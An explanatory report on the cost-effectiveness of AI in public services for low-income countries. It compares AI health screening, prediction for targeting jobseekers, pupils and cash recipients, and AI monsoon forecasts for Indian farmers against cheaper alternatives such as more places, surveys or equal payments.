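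Some AI health tools answer patients directly. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes PROMPTS, a Kenyan text-message helpdesk that uses AI to answer pregnant women's questions and passes urgent ones to health professionals. In a trial that randomised antenatal clinics, women with access reported modest improvements in knowledge, preparation for birth and care of their newborns. The usual alternative to PROMPTS is no advice between appointments, which is easier to improve on than advice from a doctor.

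### Eye screening and malaria tests

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and specialists who can spot the damage are scarce. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, randomised 105 clinic days in Bangladesh. On the AI days, software checked eligible patients with diabetes, and 331 of 494 were cleared without needing to see the specialist. Other patients took their places. Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose 40 percent, from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist-hour, and visits by all patients rose about 21 percent.

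The gain came from freeing specialists from patients who didn't need them, so it depended on having enough other patients to fill the time saved. The study had only three specialists, and one author is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which sells AI for eye examinations. Its comparison group was specialists who examined everyone. A trained technician might also be able to clear healthy eyes, but the trial did not test that or report costs per visit.

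In Rwanda, the benefit of AI screening was faster results. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, researchers screened 827 people with AI and randomised the 275 who needed a referral to get their results either at once or later, after a human had graded the images. Of those told at once, 51.5 percent went to their appointment, against 39.6 percent of those told later. Across all 275, that difference would mean about 33 more people attending. A faster human grader might achieve some of the same gain, but the AI platform was free.

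The Kenyan malaria programme is different because the AI supports a cheap treatment instead of competing with it. Many people buy malaria drugs from small shops without knowing whether they have malaria. A subsidy makes the drugs affordable, but much of it goes to people who don't need them. The World Bank reports that software in Kenyan drug shops checks malaria test results automatically, so a programme can limit its incentives to people who are infected. More customers got tested, and the cost of treatment per person who tested positive fell.

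In an invented example, the subsidy is $1 and one buyer in four has malaria. Subsidising everyone costs $4 per infected person treated. Testing all four buyers at 40 cents each and subsidising only the infected one costs $2.60. The software is worth buying if it costs less than the $1.40 saved per infected person.

### How many studies there are

These studies make up much of the useful evidence. The World Bank describes a search of more than 280,000 papers in March 2026, sorted with help from GPT-5, that found 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with its intended users and real patients in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured a causal effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care.

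The count leaves out hospital specialties, so it understates what is known about medical AI in general. It is about right for an official in a poor country, but most of the 17 would still not compare the tool with the cheaper care the official has in mind.

### When screening finds more cases than clinics can treat

Finding a case helps only if treatment follows, and the people who find cases often don't run the clinics that treat them. Suppose a clinic can treat 100 patients a month and now diagnoses and treats 80. New screening software costs $10,000 a month and raises the number of diagnoses to 150. The software costs $143 per extra diagnosis, but $500 per extra patient treated, because the clinic has room for only 20 more. That excludes the cost of treating them. If the clinic were already full, the software wouldn't increase the number of patients treated, and could help only by changing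 who is treated first.

The eye studies suggest that AI screening may not lead to more treatment. In Bangladesh, the clinic completed many more visits on AI days because the software handled some of them alone, but the number of eye treatments scheduled per day did not rise (0.61 with AI and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance). In Rwanda, nearly half of the people who got an instant result did not go to the eye clinic. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a systematic review, found only six studies of whether patients turn up after AI screening, two of them randomised. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a trial with 2,364 people to test attendance after screening where results usually take two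 to four weeks.

Treating tuberculosis with a course of pills takes less specialist time than eye treatment, so laboratory capacity may be the tighter limit, and software can ease it. Garg and colleagues estimate that one standard testing machine can handle 2,008 samples a year. Testing everyone with a symptom at the Nigerian camps would have kept it busy for about 18 months, and testing everyone with a high AI score for less than five months. A district with one machine and a long queue might therefore gain more from the software than its cost per case suggests, while a district with an idle machine could screen more people by asking whether they have a cough.

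## When is better prediction worth more than more places or more staff?

Many public AI systems, like the tuberculosis software that scores X-rays, only help to choose who gets a scarce service. A weather forecast is useful to every farmer who hears it, but a list of pupils likely to drop out helps nobody until a counsellor has time to see them. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless someone acts, for example by providing tutoring. Spending on better predictions therefore competes with spending on more counsellors.

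### The price of reaching ten more people

Suppose a city has 100 places on a job-coaching scheme, and 40 of the 100 people it picks need the help, a hit rate of 40 percent. A better model that raised the hit rate to 50 percent would reach ten more people who need coaching. So would adding 25 places, if 40 percent of the extra people also needed it. The better model is therefore worth at most the price of 25 places, which is $10,000 at $400 a place. A city that pays $30,000 for the model could have bought 75 places instead and reached 30 more people who need coaching.

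"At most" is right because the 25 extra places also serve 15 people who need coaching less but may still benefit from it.

However, hit rates usually fall as a programme grows. If the city already gives places first to the people most likely to need help, a smaller share of the next 25 will need it. If only one in four needs help, the city must add 40 places to reach ten more people who do, and the model is worth up to $16,000.

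The size of the scheme matters even more. With ten places, raising the hit rate from 40 to 50 percent reaches one extra person. Adding two or three places would do the same, so the model is worth about $1,000. With 10,000 places, the same improvement reaches 1,000 extra people and is worth about $1 million. Software often costs about as much to build for a small scheme as for a large one, so a model that isn't worth the money for one town can be worth it for a whole country.

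### Perdomo's model

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, analyzes this trade-off with a general model. Each person would gain some amount from a service, and the gains follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The government can serve only a share α of the population, so it predicts each person's gain from the facts it has and serves the people with the highest predictions. The predictor explains a share r² of the variation in gains, from 0 (no better than a lottery) to 1 (perfect).

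The benefit per member of the population is then:

V = αμ + rσφ(z)

Here z is how many standard deviations above average a person's prediction must be to get a place, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A lottery would achieve αμ, and prediction adds rσφ(z). If everyone would gain about the same, σ is close to zero and a lottery is nearly as good as any AI system.

The government can improve V in two ways:

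- Serving slightly more people adds μ + rσz per unit of α.
- Predicting slightly better adds σφ(z) per unit of r, which is about σαz when α is small.

The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from serving slightly more people divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. Dividing one line by the other gives:

ratio ≈ (1/α) × (r + μ/(σz))

When people's gains vary widely relative to the average gain, the last term is small and the ratio is roughly r/α. Perdomo proved that, for equal small increases in α and r, the true ratio is between one quarter of the full expression and the full expression when α is below 5 percent.

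The α is in the denominator because better prediction only improves the choice of who gets a place, and with fewer places there are fewer choices to improve. An extra place always helps one more person.

For a programme that can serve 2 percent of people, with a predictor that explains 9 percent of the variation (r = 0.3), the short formula gives a ratio of 15, and a direct calculation with μ set to zero gives about 12. At a ratio of 12, serving 3 percent of people instead of 2 would do as much good as raising r from 0.30 to 0.42, which would double the variation explained from 9 to 18 percent.

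A ratio of 12 doesn't mean that the government should buy places, because places may be expensive. Perdomo's rule is to serve more people when:

ratio × (cost of slightly better prediction ÷ cost of slightly more access) > 1

If the population is 100,000 and a place costs $400, one more percentage point of access costs $400,000. Dividing by 12 gives about $33,000. The government should improve the predictor first if raising r by 0.01 costs less than that, and otherwise add places. Perdomo notes that better prediction usually requires new information about people, such as surveys or medical tests, which cost money and reduce privacy. A better algorithm using the same data may not help much.

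For yes-or-no benefits, such as graduating or not, the ratio rises even faster as places become scarcer, roughly as 1/α raised to the power 1/(1 − r²). Unless places cost vastly more than prediction, Perdomo advises for these benefits adding places until the programme can serve about as many people as would benefit, and only then improving the predictor.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The service must benefit most people, and the model doesn't count the harm that prediction can prevent when, for example, a medical test is invasive. The government must know its costs. It must also predict how much each person would *gain*, but most public systems predict who is at risk, and the people at highest risk don't always gain the most from help. The model also adds up everyone's gains regardless of who receives them.

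Perdomo also considers spending the money on improving the service itself. Raising the average gain by a small amount adds that amount times α, so it is worth about as much as better prediction and usually far less than wider access.

### Finding the people in most trouble

Many agencies care less about the total gain than about finding the worst-off. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025), a government wants to find the worst-off share β of the population and can look closely at a share α. Success is the fraction of the worst-off that it finds, rather than the total gain.

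They showed that if the predictor explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variation, and the agency can screen no more people than there are in the group it is trying to find, one more percentage point of capacity finds at least as many of the worst-off as one more percentage point of variation explained. Better prediction is worth most when the agency knows almost nothing about people, or when it already knows almost everything and has just enough capacity for everyone in need.

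One study tested this on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. About 15 percent of cases met Germany's definition of long-term unemployment, which is more than a year out of work. A model trained on earlier records explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people who lost their jobs in 2015 stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

If caseworkers could see 10 percent of jobseekers, the model would lead them to 28 percent of the long-term unemployed. If they could see 25 percent, it would lead them to 56 percent. For every 1,000 jobseekers, that means finding 42 long-term unemployed people with 100 appointments and 84 with 250. The hit rate falls from 42 percent for the first 100 appointments to 28 percent for the next 150, so an employment office with 100 appointments would need between 24 and 36 more to find ten more people.

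To find three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to see about 40 percent of all jobseekers. Many of them would turn out to be fine, but the analysis assumes that seeing them does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview with a caseworker and much less so for a tax investigation.

A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper lost only 1 to 8 percent of the full model's value, depending on capacity. Caseworkers could understand it, and an office could make up the loss by seeing slightly more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, 2026) later found that most of the benefit of prediction came from records of a jobseeker's past dealings with the employment agency. Demographic details and other records added little.

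The same 2026 paper contains the best evidence that these conclusions can reverse. It simulated cash payments in Ethiopia using a survey of 4,694 households. Finding out whether a household was poor cost $13 and each payment was $100, both adjusted for local prices. When the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, an extra point of capacity did far more good than an extra point of survey coverage. But the extra capacity also cost about eight times as much, so a dollar spent on either did about the same good. A typical programme, with data on 20 percent of households and payments for 5 percent, already had about the right balance between the two.

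When the researchers instead valued a dollar more highly the poorer its recipient, as is standard in development economics, the best plan changed to spending much of the early budget on surveys. Under the simple count, a family just below the poverty line mattered as much as the poorest family in the country, so there was less reason to tell them apart. Officials should choose between these ways of counting before anyone calculates whether a better model is worth buying, because the choice is not a technical one.

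### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year it estimated how likely each public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 was to finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil, including test scores, attendance and family income. School counsellors could look up the estimates, and about two thirds of districts did so regularly.

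In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils to find out whether the system worked. The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, but they ranked pupils correctly by risk, which is what a school needs to decide whom to help first. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high-risk.

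The effect on graduation was harder to measure because the state did not assign the system by lottery. The researchers instead compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so a gap in their graduation rates should be due to the label. Pupils who got it were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the plausible range was from 2 points less likely to 12 points more likely.

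This result is uncertain, though it is often reported as a failure. Five points would be a large gain, about the difference between a Wisconsin school in the 35th percentile for graduation and one in the 85th. The method also doesn't measure effects on pupils far from the cut-off. Randomised trials of similar systems are more discouraging. One, in 73 schools, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither lasted long enough to measure graduation properly.

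One likely reason for the weak effect is that the scores did not come with any help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did for the pupils. A busy counsellor could agree with the list and still have no time to act on it.

The scores could also have sent help to the wrong pupils. Among pupils with a true graduation rate of 80 percent, white pupils had a predicted chance of graduating of around 35 percent and other pupils around 60 percent. A school that started with the lowest predictions would have reached the white pupils first.

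Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including data on individual pupils, and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and average income. Among the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61 percent of those chosen by the first model graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those chosen by the second.

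Whether seven points matter depends on how the help works. Perdomo and colleagues argue that if tutoring adds five points to the graduation chance of anyone who is not already nearly certain to graduate, both groups gain equally and the individual data are useless. They add that pupils in the school-based group had better attendance and test scores, and so might respond better to help.

If help only works on pupils who would otherwise have failed to graduate, the individual scores have some value. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so a group of 11 percent is about 7,150 pupils. The group chosen by the individual model contains roughly 2,800 future non-graduates, and the school-based group about 2,300. In the school-based group, 32 percent of pupils are future non-graduates. At that rate, reaching another 500 would take about 1,600 more places, and probably more because the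 rate would fall as the group grew. Using individual data would then be equivalent to adding 22 percent more places, a respectable return if the state already holds the data and pays only to run the model. No one has tested which description of the help is closer to the truth.

Simple information works well in Wisconsin because poverty there is concentrated. Five of the state's more than 500 schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. Helping a whole school can also include measures that can't be given to a single pupil, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools and districts is a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

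Targeting whole schools misses struggling pupils in successful ones. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their results to places like New York City without further work. And in eviction prevention, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite a study in which outreach to individually chosen tenants did much better than outreach to whole neighbourhoods. Before paying for individual predictions, an agency can check how concentrated need is in particular schools or districts, often with data it already publishes.

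### Phone data and cash in Togo and Bangladesh

Governments that give cash to the poor often do not know who is poor. To find out, they usually use a *proxy means test*, in which surveyors visit each household and record things such as its size and roof material, and a formula estimates its spending. Phone records are a cheaper way to identify the poor. Poorer people buy credit, use data and move around differently from richer people, and a model can learn these differences from a few thousand households whose spending is known.

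During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo, in West Africa, used phone records in an emergency payment scheme. Its government and the charity GiveDirectly expanded the scheme to 100 of the poorest of the country's 397 cantons, which are small districts. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) describes how people applied through a short text-based form and received five monthly payments on their phones. Hundreds of thousands of people got money between November 2020 and August 2021.

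In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from Togo and compared it with a newer programme in Cox's Bazar, southern Bangladesh. They counted 106,000 households there, measured the spending of about 5,000 and, with the households' consent, obtained phone records from all four phone companies. GiveDirectly then paid about $300 each to 22,000 households.

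| | Togo | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per household screened | $24 | $50 |
| Share of households to be paid | 29% | 21% |
| Poorest households found by lottery | 29% | 21% |
| Found by location alone | 48% | 24% |
| Found with phone data | 50% | 32% |
| Found with a household survey | 63% | 52% |
| Benefit with phone data | 68% | 45% |
| Benefit with a household survey | 66% | 59% |

The last two rows show each method's benefit as a percentage of what free and perfect targeting would achieve. The calculation values a dollar more when it goes to a poorer household and subtracts the cost of targeting. Surveys were more accurate in both countries, but phone data had a slightly higher benefit in Togo because it left more money for the payments.

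Phone data did better in Togo than in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, partly because the Togo data covered a whole country, where rich and poor differ widely, while Cox's Bazar is small and fairly uniformly poor. The Togo comparison also left out households without a matched phone number, which makes the phone method look better. The Bangladesh comparison kept those households and ranked them last.

In Togo, as in Wisconsin, simple information about place did nearly as well. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have reached 48 percent of the poorest households, compared with 50 percent using phone data. This national comparison does not quite match the choice officials faced, because they had already limited the programme to poor cantons and needed a way to choose recipients within them.

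Cost estimates deserve as much scrutiny as accuracy. Aiken and colleagues put the cost of surveying Togo's 207,000 households at $311,650. That total works out to $1.25 per household plus fixed costs, although they report a cost of $4 per household in Togo. At $4, the surveys would have cost about $880,000, and the phone method would have had a clearer advantage. But their $46,600 figure for the phone method covers only the spending survey that trained the model, not the researchers' time.

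The choice between phone data and surveys depends mostly on the budget for each household that the government has to consider. At a typical survey cost of $4 a household, phone data is better for budgets below $15 per household if it is as accurate as in Bangladesh, and below $51 if it is as accurate as in Togo. Of 95 countries with available figures, 66 spend more than $51, so surveys would be better there on either assumption. Ten spend less than $15, and the other 19 spend between $15 and $51.

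Governments also reuse surveys for several years, so surveys cost less than these figures suggest. But as the data age, accuracy falls by about nine percentage points a year, according to one estimate. Models based on phone data go out of date too.

In the main comparison in Bangladesh, phone targeting found fewer of the poorest households than surveys did, although GiveDirectly says it "matched survey-based methods". Phone data found 32 percent of these households, a ten-question survey 42 percent, and a longer survey 52 percent. Asking a community meeting to name its poorest members found 26 percent and cost more than using phone data.

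### Giving something to everyone

A government could also divide the money equally. In Togo, sharing $5 million among 207,000 households would have given each about $24, with about $1.45 million going to the poorest 29 percent. Phone targeting gives about $82 each to 60,000 households. Half of those households are among the poorest 29 percent, so that group receives about $2.5 million, but around 30,000 of the poorest households get nothing.

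The errors are worse in Bangladesh. Phone targeting there would deliver about $1.6 million to the poorest 21 percent, compared with about $1.05 million if everyone got the same amount, and it would miss roughly two thirds of that group. Targeting by household survey would deliver about $2.5 million to them and miss about half.

Even poor targeting can send more money to the poor than equal shares would, but it leaves many of them out. Which is better depends on whether it is worse for a poor family to receive a quarter of what it might have or to have a large chance of receiving nothing. In their Ethiopian simulation, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues found that it was better to make large payments to a few households when the budget was small, and smaller payments to many when it was larger. When the planner could also vary spending on surveys, this switch was more gradual.

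Selecting recipients makes less sense where nearly everyone is in need. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) studied a programme for the "ultra-poor" in Afghanistan, where 62 percent of the other households were also below the national poverty line. A payment that missed the ultra-poor would usually still have gone to a poor household.

Selection can also reduce trust in a programme, which none of these calculations include. In Bangladesh, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community meetings fair than the phone-based method. The comparison is rough, because the two programmes paid very different amounts at different times and organisers explained almost nothing about the phone method. Still, with equal payments, no official has to explain to a family why a model ranked it too high to qualify.

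### Where prediction wins

Scarcity alone is a poor argument for buying AI, because it also makes each extra place more valuable. Severe rationing favours prediction when no one can add places at a reasonable price. In the first months of a vaccination campaign, for example, a health service cannot buy more doses at any price. Israeli officials in that position used risk predictions to decide who should be vaccinated first. The prediction-access ratio is irrelevant when access is practically impossible to expand, although a simple rule based on age may still achieve most of the benefit.

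Prediction is also worth buying when an agency chooses people more or less at random, for instance by serving whoever applies first. Among the German jobseekers, moving from random choice to a modest model helped more than an equal increase in capacity, once caseworkers could see at least a tenth of them. A one-page rule can provide much of that gain, so this is a good reason to start predicting but not much of a reason to buy the most advanced system. An agency that already has a reasonable rule should consider adding staff first.

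Urgent crises are a better case for AI, because aid that arrives late may be worth much less. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, GiveDirectly had to estimate by hand which of the island's million homes were damaged, a slow process that gave incomplete results. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* reports that in 2023 a Google tool that detects damage from images helped the charity respond six times faster. The author used to lead GiveDirectly's work on AI, and experience may explain part of the speedup. But the software sped up a form of aid already backed by strong evidence. Recipients benefit from faster damage mapping only if the payments are fast too.

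AI also has an advantage where no list of households exists. The registries that proxy means tests rely on cover a median of 21 percent of households in low- and middle-income countries, from less than 1 percent in Belize to over 99 percent in Argentina. A government with no registry would have to survey millions of people before paying anyone, which might take longer than the crisis lasts. But a government with a complete and recent registry already has better information than phone records can provide.

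In Afghanistan, where surveys can be difficult or dangerous, phone data identified ultra-poor households almost as accurately as the usual survey methods. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) measures accuracy as the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor, so guessing would score 0.50. Phone data scored 0.68, a survey of household possessions 0.73, and a much longer survey of spending 0.71. A government that cannot send surveyors safely would lose little accuracy by using phone records, provided that it can find another way to reach families without a phone.

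## When is AI itself the cheaper intervention?

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers, at a total cost of about $1 million. Governments must ration cash and counselling, but they don't have to ration forecasts, because one farmer's use of a forecast leaves just as much for the next. Forecasting should therefore be one of the most likely cases in which AI is the cheapest way to help people.

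### How the forecasts are made

Many Indian farmers have no irrigation and plant when the summer rains arrive. Planting early gives crops longer to grow, but seeds that sprout after a first burst of rain can die if a dry spell follows. Farmers therefore need to know when continuous rain will start locally. The India Meteorological Department already predicted, weeks ahead, when the monsoon would reach Kerala in the far south, but that date is only weakly related to when the rains start elsewhere.

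In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe a local forecast of when the rains start. They defined the start as the first five-day wet spell with at least the rainfall typical of such a spell in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within a month. They then estimated what a farmer would expect without any forecast. In one area, the rains have usually started by 26 June, so historical dates alone give a 9 percent chance that they will start in the following week. If the rains haven't started by then, which a farmer can see, the chance rises to 42 percent.

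Two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then predicted rainfall for the coming weeks. Neither can reliably predict a dry spell more than a month away, so a statistical model combined their forecasts with probabilities drawn from 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. The statistical model gave more weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when one usually marks the true start of the rains.

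This blending was essential because, more than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not beat the expectations of a farmer who knew the usual dates and had noticed that the rains were late. The blend did, although its advantage shrank the further ahead it forecast. One week ahead, it scored about 15 percent better than those expectations on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened.

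Conventional forecasting was not much worse than AI forecasting. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models and a leading physics-based one. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those from using the historical average date. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than that average in recent years, though the physics-based model and one AI model beat it up to about three weeks ahead.

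AI's main advantage is its price. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) notes that traditional forecasting may need hundreds of millions of dollars in infrastructure, while some AI models run on a desktop computer. Researchers can also rerun an AI model cheaply on past seasons, which is especially useful when the event they want to predict happens once a year.

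The forecasts looked especially good in 2025. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for almost three weeks, and the AI forecasts predicted the pause. Aitken and colleagues explain that the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, but the historical averages did unusually badly.

Delivery was less impressive. In seven of the 28 forecast areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across, the rains had started, by the farming definition, before the first message went out.

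### What farmers do with an earlier forecast

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant trial, which randomised 250 villages in the southern Indian state of Telangana. Farmers in 100 villages got a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon, those in 50 were offered weather insurance, and those in the other 100 got neither.

The forecast was for an average start date, so whether it was good or bad news depended on when a farmer had expected the monsoon. Farmers who had expected it later learned that they would have a longer season, and they cultivated 21 percent more land, spent 31 percent more and were a third more likely to plant cash crops. Those who had expected it earlier cultivated 22 percent less land. Farmers who had guessed correctly changed little.

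The effect on income is much less clear. July floods, which the forecast did not cover, destroyed crops. Farmers who had expanded did not earn more. Farm profits fell by about $400 among those who had cut back, although that estimate is very imprecise, and some of them seem to have earned more outside farming. Across all farmers who got the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7 percent and an index of welfare rose by 0.06 SD. The insurance produced no such improvement. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, food consumption in the comparison villages was $13.22 per person a month, so a 7 percent rise is about 93 cents a month.

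This trial tested a forecast from a statistical method at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, not the AI forecast. Researchers delivered it to households with the backing of a respected crop institute. Telangana was not among the 13 states in the 2025 programme. The forecast was right in the year of the trial, but J-PAL reports that it would have been right in about 73 percent of the past 50 years. A farmer who followed it every year would sometimes plan for the wrong season, and the trial did not measure the resulting losses.

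The Innovation Commission counts six good randomised trials of weather forecasts for farmers and finds that recipients changed their behaviour in five. In the other trial, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month that mixed weather with prices and crop advice. Another text message costs a ministry almost nothing, but it may make farmers less attentive to the rest.

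### How good the return is

According to the Innovation Commission, sending the 2025 forecasts cost under half a cent per farmer, or about 2.7 cents with forecasting and message testing included. The Nobel-winning economist Michael Kremer, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, estimates that such forecasts probably generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent.

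That estimate is easy to reproduce. Four trials found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, and $5 divided by 2.7 cents is 185. But none of the four tested a forecast of the monsoon's start. The messages included prices in Colombia, were mainly farming advice in the Indian state of Odisha, and were short-range forecasts in Pakistan and Benin. The calculation also assumes that a farmer who gets a text message from the ministry gains as much as one in a trial.

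Kremer is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded Precision Development, the charity that designed the messages, and co-directs the Chicago initiative that chose the AI models. The Innovation Commission's secretariat is also at the University of Chicago.

Even so, the programme pays for itself if one farmer in 185 gains $5. If one in ten does, the average gain per farmer is 50 cents, about 18 times the cost. A return of 100 to 1 would need more than half of them to gain $5, and farmers in a quarter of the areas got their first message too late. The evidence is good enough to call the forecasts good value, but it doesn't establish the hundredfold return.

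Cash is the natural comparison, because the ministry found the farmers through a scheme that already pays them. The same $1 million split equally would have given each farmer 2.7 cents.

The forecasts compare much less favorably with bed nets. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved, $1 million spent on nets would save about 190 to 340 lives. If farmers gain an average of 50 cents each, the forecasts add $19 million to farm income, or $56,000 to $100,000 for each life that nets would have saved. A donor might face this choice, though an agriculture ministry does not.

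Better evidence on the size of the gain will be hard to get. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether farmers change their decisions, because a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a smaller harvest in return for less risk. Such measurements can show that a forecast is worth something to farmers who understand it, but not how much, which is needed to compare forecasts with other spending.

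Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a trial within the 2025 programme in which 57 blocks (local districts) in Odisha got voice calls as well as texts, while 61 got texts alone. Because both groups got texts, the trial can measure the added effect of the calls but not the effect of the texts, which were all that nearly all of the programme's 38 million farmers received.

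Governments have begun using AI forecasts without waiting for that answer. The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts for 3,196 blocks in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The commentator Tina Latif writes in *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026) that AIM for Scale, a programme that helped pay for the Indian forecasts, is expanding to 11 countries.

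### The first copy is the expensive one

The economic argument for AI is strongest where a system costs a lot to build and almost nothing to extend to more people, as with India's forecasts. Sending the messages cost at most $190,000, so roughly $840,000 went on forecasting and testing. A smaller country that had to spend the same $840,000 before its first message would have a higher cost per person because it would reach fewer people.

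| Farmers reached | Cost per farmer | Share who must gain $5 to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 38 million | $0.03 | 0.5% |
| 5 million | $0.17 | 3.4% |
| 1 million | $0.84 | 17% |
| 100,000 | $8.37 | Impossible |

This is probably too pessimistic, since many of India's costs were one-off and other countries can reuse the method. But Odisha's voice service suggests that the pattern is real. The Innovation Commission reports that the service's annual cost fell from $0.76 per farmer to under $0.20 as it grew from 1.4 million farmers to 5 million, which implies a total of about $1 million a year at either size.

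Digital services can also run out of capacity. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public list of economists' trials, Odisha's phone system could not handle forecast calls to all blocks, so a lottery decided which ones got them.

India also started with a list of more than 100 million farmers' phone numbers and a century of rainfall records, which other countries may lack. The long rainfall record is less important than it may seem, because Aitken and colleagues found that the blend lost little accuracy when they trained it on fewer years. A country without a phone list could use radio, which is cheap but can't tailor the message as precisely to each place.

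Phone lists also leave people out. Many of the 2025 recipients came from a scheme for farmers who own land, so tenants and labourers were less likely to get the forecasts directly. Neighbours may pass them on. The Innovation Commission cites evidence of this from Pakistan, but Burlig and colleagues found no sign of it in Telangana. The World Bank notes that phone ownership is still limited in low-income countries, and that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. That favours text messages and calls over AI services that need an app.

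**Suppliers' prices.** The Indian forecasts used models that anyone can download, so no supplier can raise the price of the version the government already has. A ministry that relies on a company's chatbot is more exposed, because the company may charge less than the service costs to run, or nothing, until customers depend on it. A buyer usually can't see the supplier's costs, but it can check whether the purchase would still be worthwhile after a large price rise. At ten times the price, fees for the AI assistant in the Nairobi clinics would be about $80 for each treatment failure avoided, on the trial's best estimate, and that might still be acceptable. Tools that are barely worth buying at today's price are riskier. Open models may also become a weaker safeguard over time, since their share of notable new releases has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank.

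### When there is no expert to hire

Poor countries have so few radiologists, and training one takes so long, that no realistic budget would put one in every rural clinic within a few years. Spending on software that reads X-rays in those clinics therefore does not deprive anyone of a radiologist.

The same reasoning applies to many skilled jobs. The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 percent in rich ones. It could make 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones, so poorer countries have nearly as much to gain from AI assistance despite the lower risk of replacement.

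The lack of an available expert is a strong reason not to compare AI with one, but AI still needs to be compared with what people can do without it. In the Nigerian tuberculosis camps, no radiologist was available, yet asking people about any symptom found cases more cheaply than adding the X-ray software. The farmers had no local forecaster either, but they knew the usual dates and could see the sky, and the AI models alone could not improve on that more than a week ahead.

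Advice can also be worse than no advice. The Center for Global Development describes a randomised trial in Nairobi of a business coach that ran on ChatGPT and advised small-business owners through WhatsApp. Profits and revenue rose for owners who were already successful and fell for those who were struggling. The struggling owners were presumably the least able to pay a human consultant, so a policy of offering AI where human advice is scarce would have given it to them first.

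### Making a proven programme cheaper

AI can extend interventions that already work instead of competing with them. The Center for Global Development proposes sorting AI investments into three groups: those that extend solutions with good evidence, those that tackle known but unsolved problems, such as developing hardier crops, and those that explore uses nobody has yet imagined. Its example of the third group is mobile money, because the payment service M-Pesa appeared 24 years after mobile phones went on sale. The Center expects risk and possible reward to rise from the first group to the third, and sees the clearest opportunities in the first.

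Monsoon forecasts belong in the first group because farmers already used this kind of information and AI made it available in more places. In 2024, before the AI programme, the ministry sent forecasts made without AI to more than nine million farmers, according to Precision Development's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*. Only 850,000 of them, all in Telangana, got a prediction of when the monsoon would start, because organisers chose districts where that forecast was accurate. The AI blend let the ministry send predicted start dates to farmers in 13 other states.

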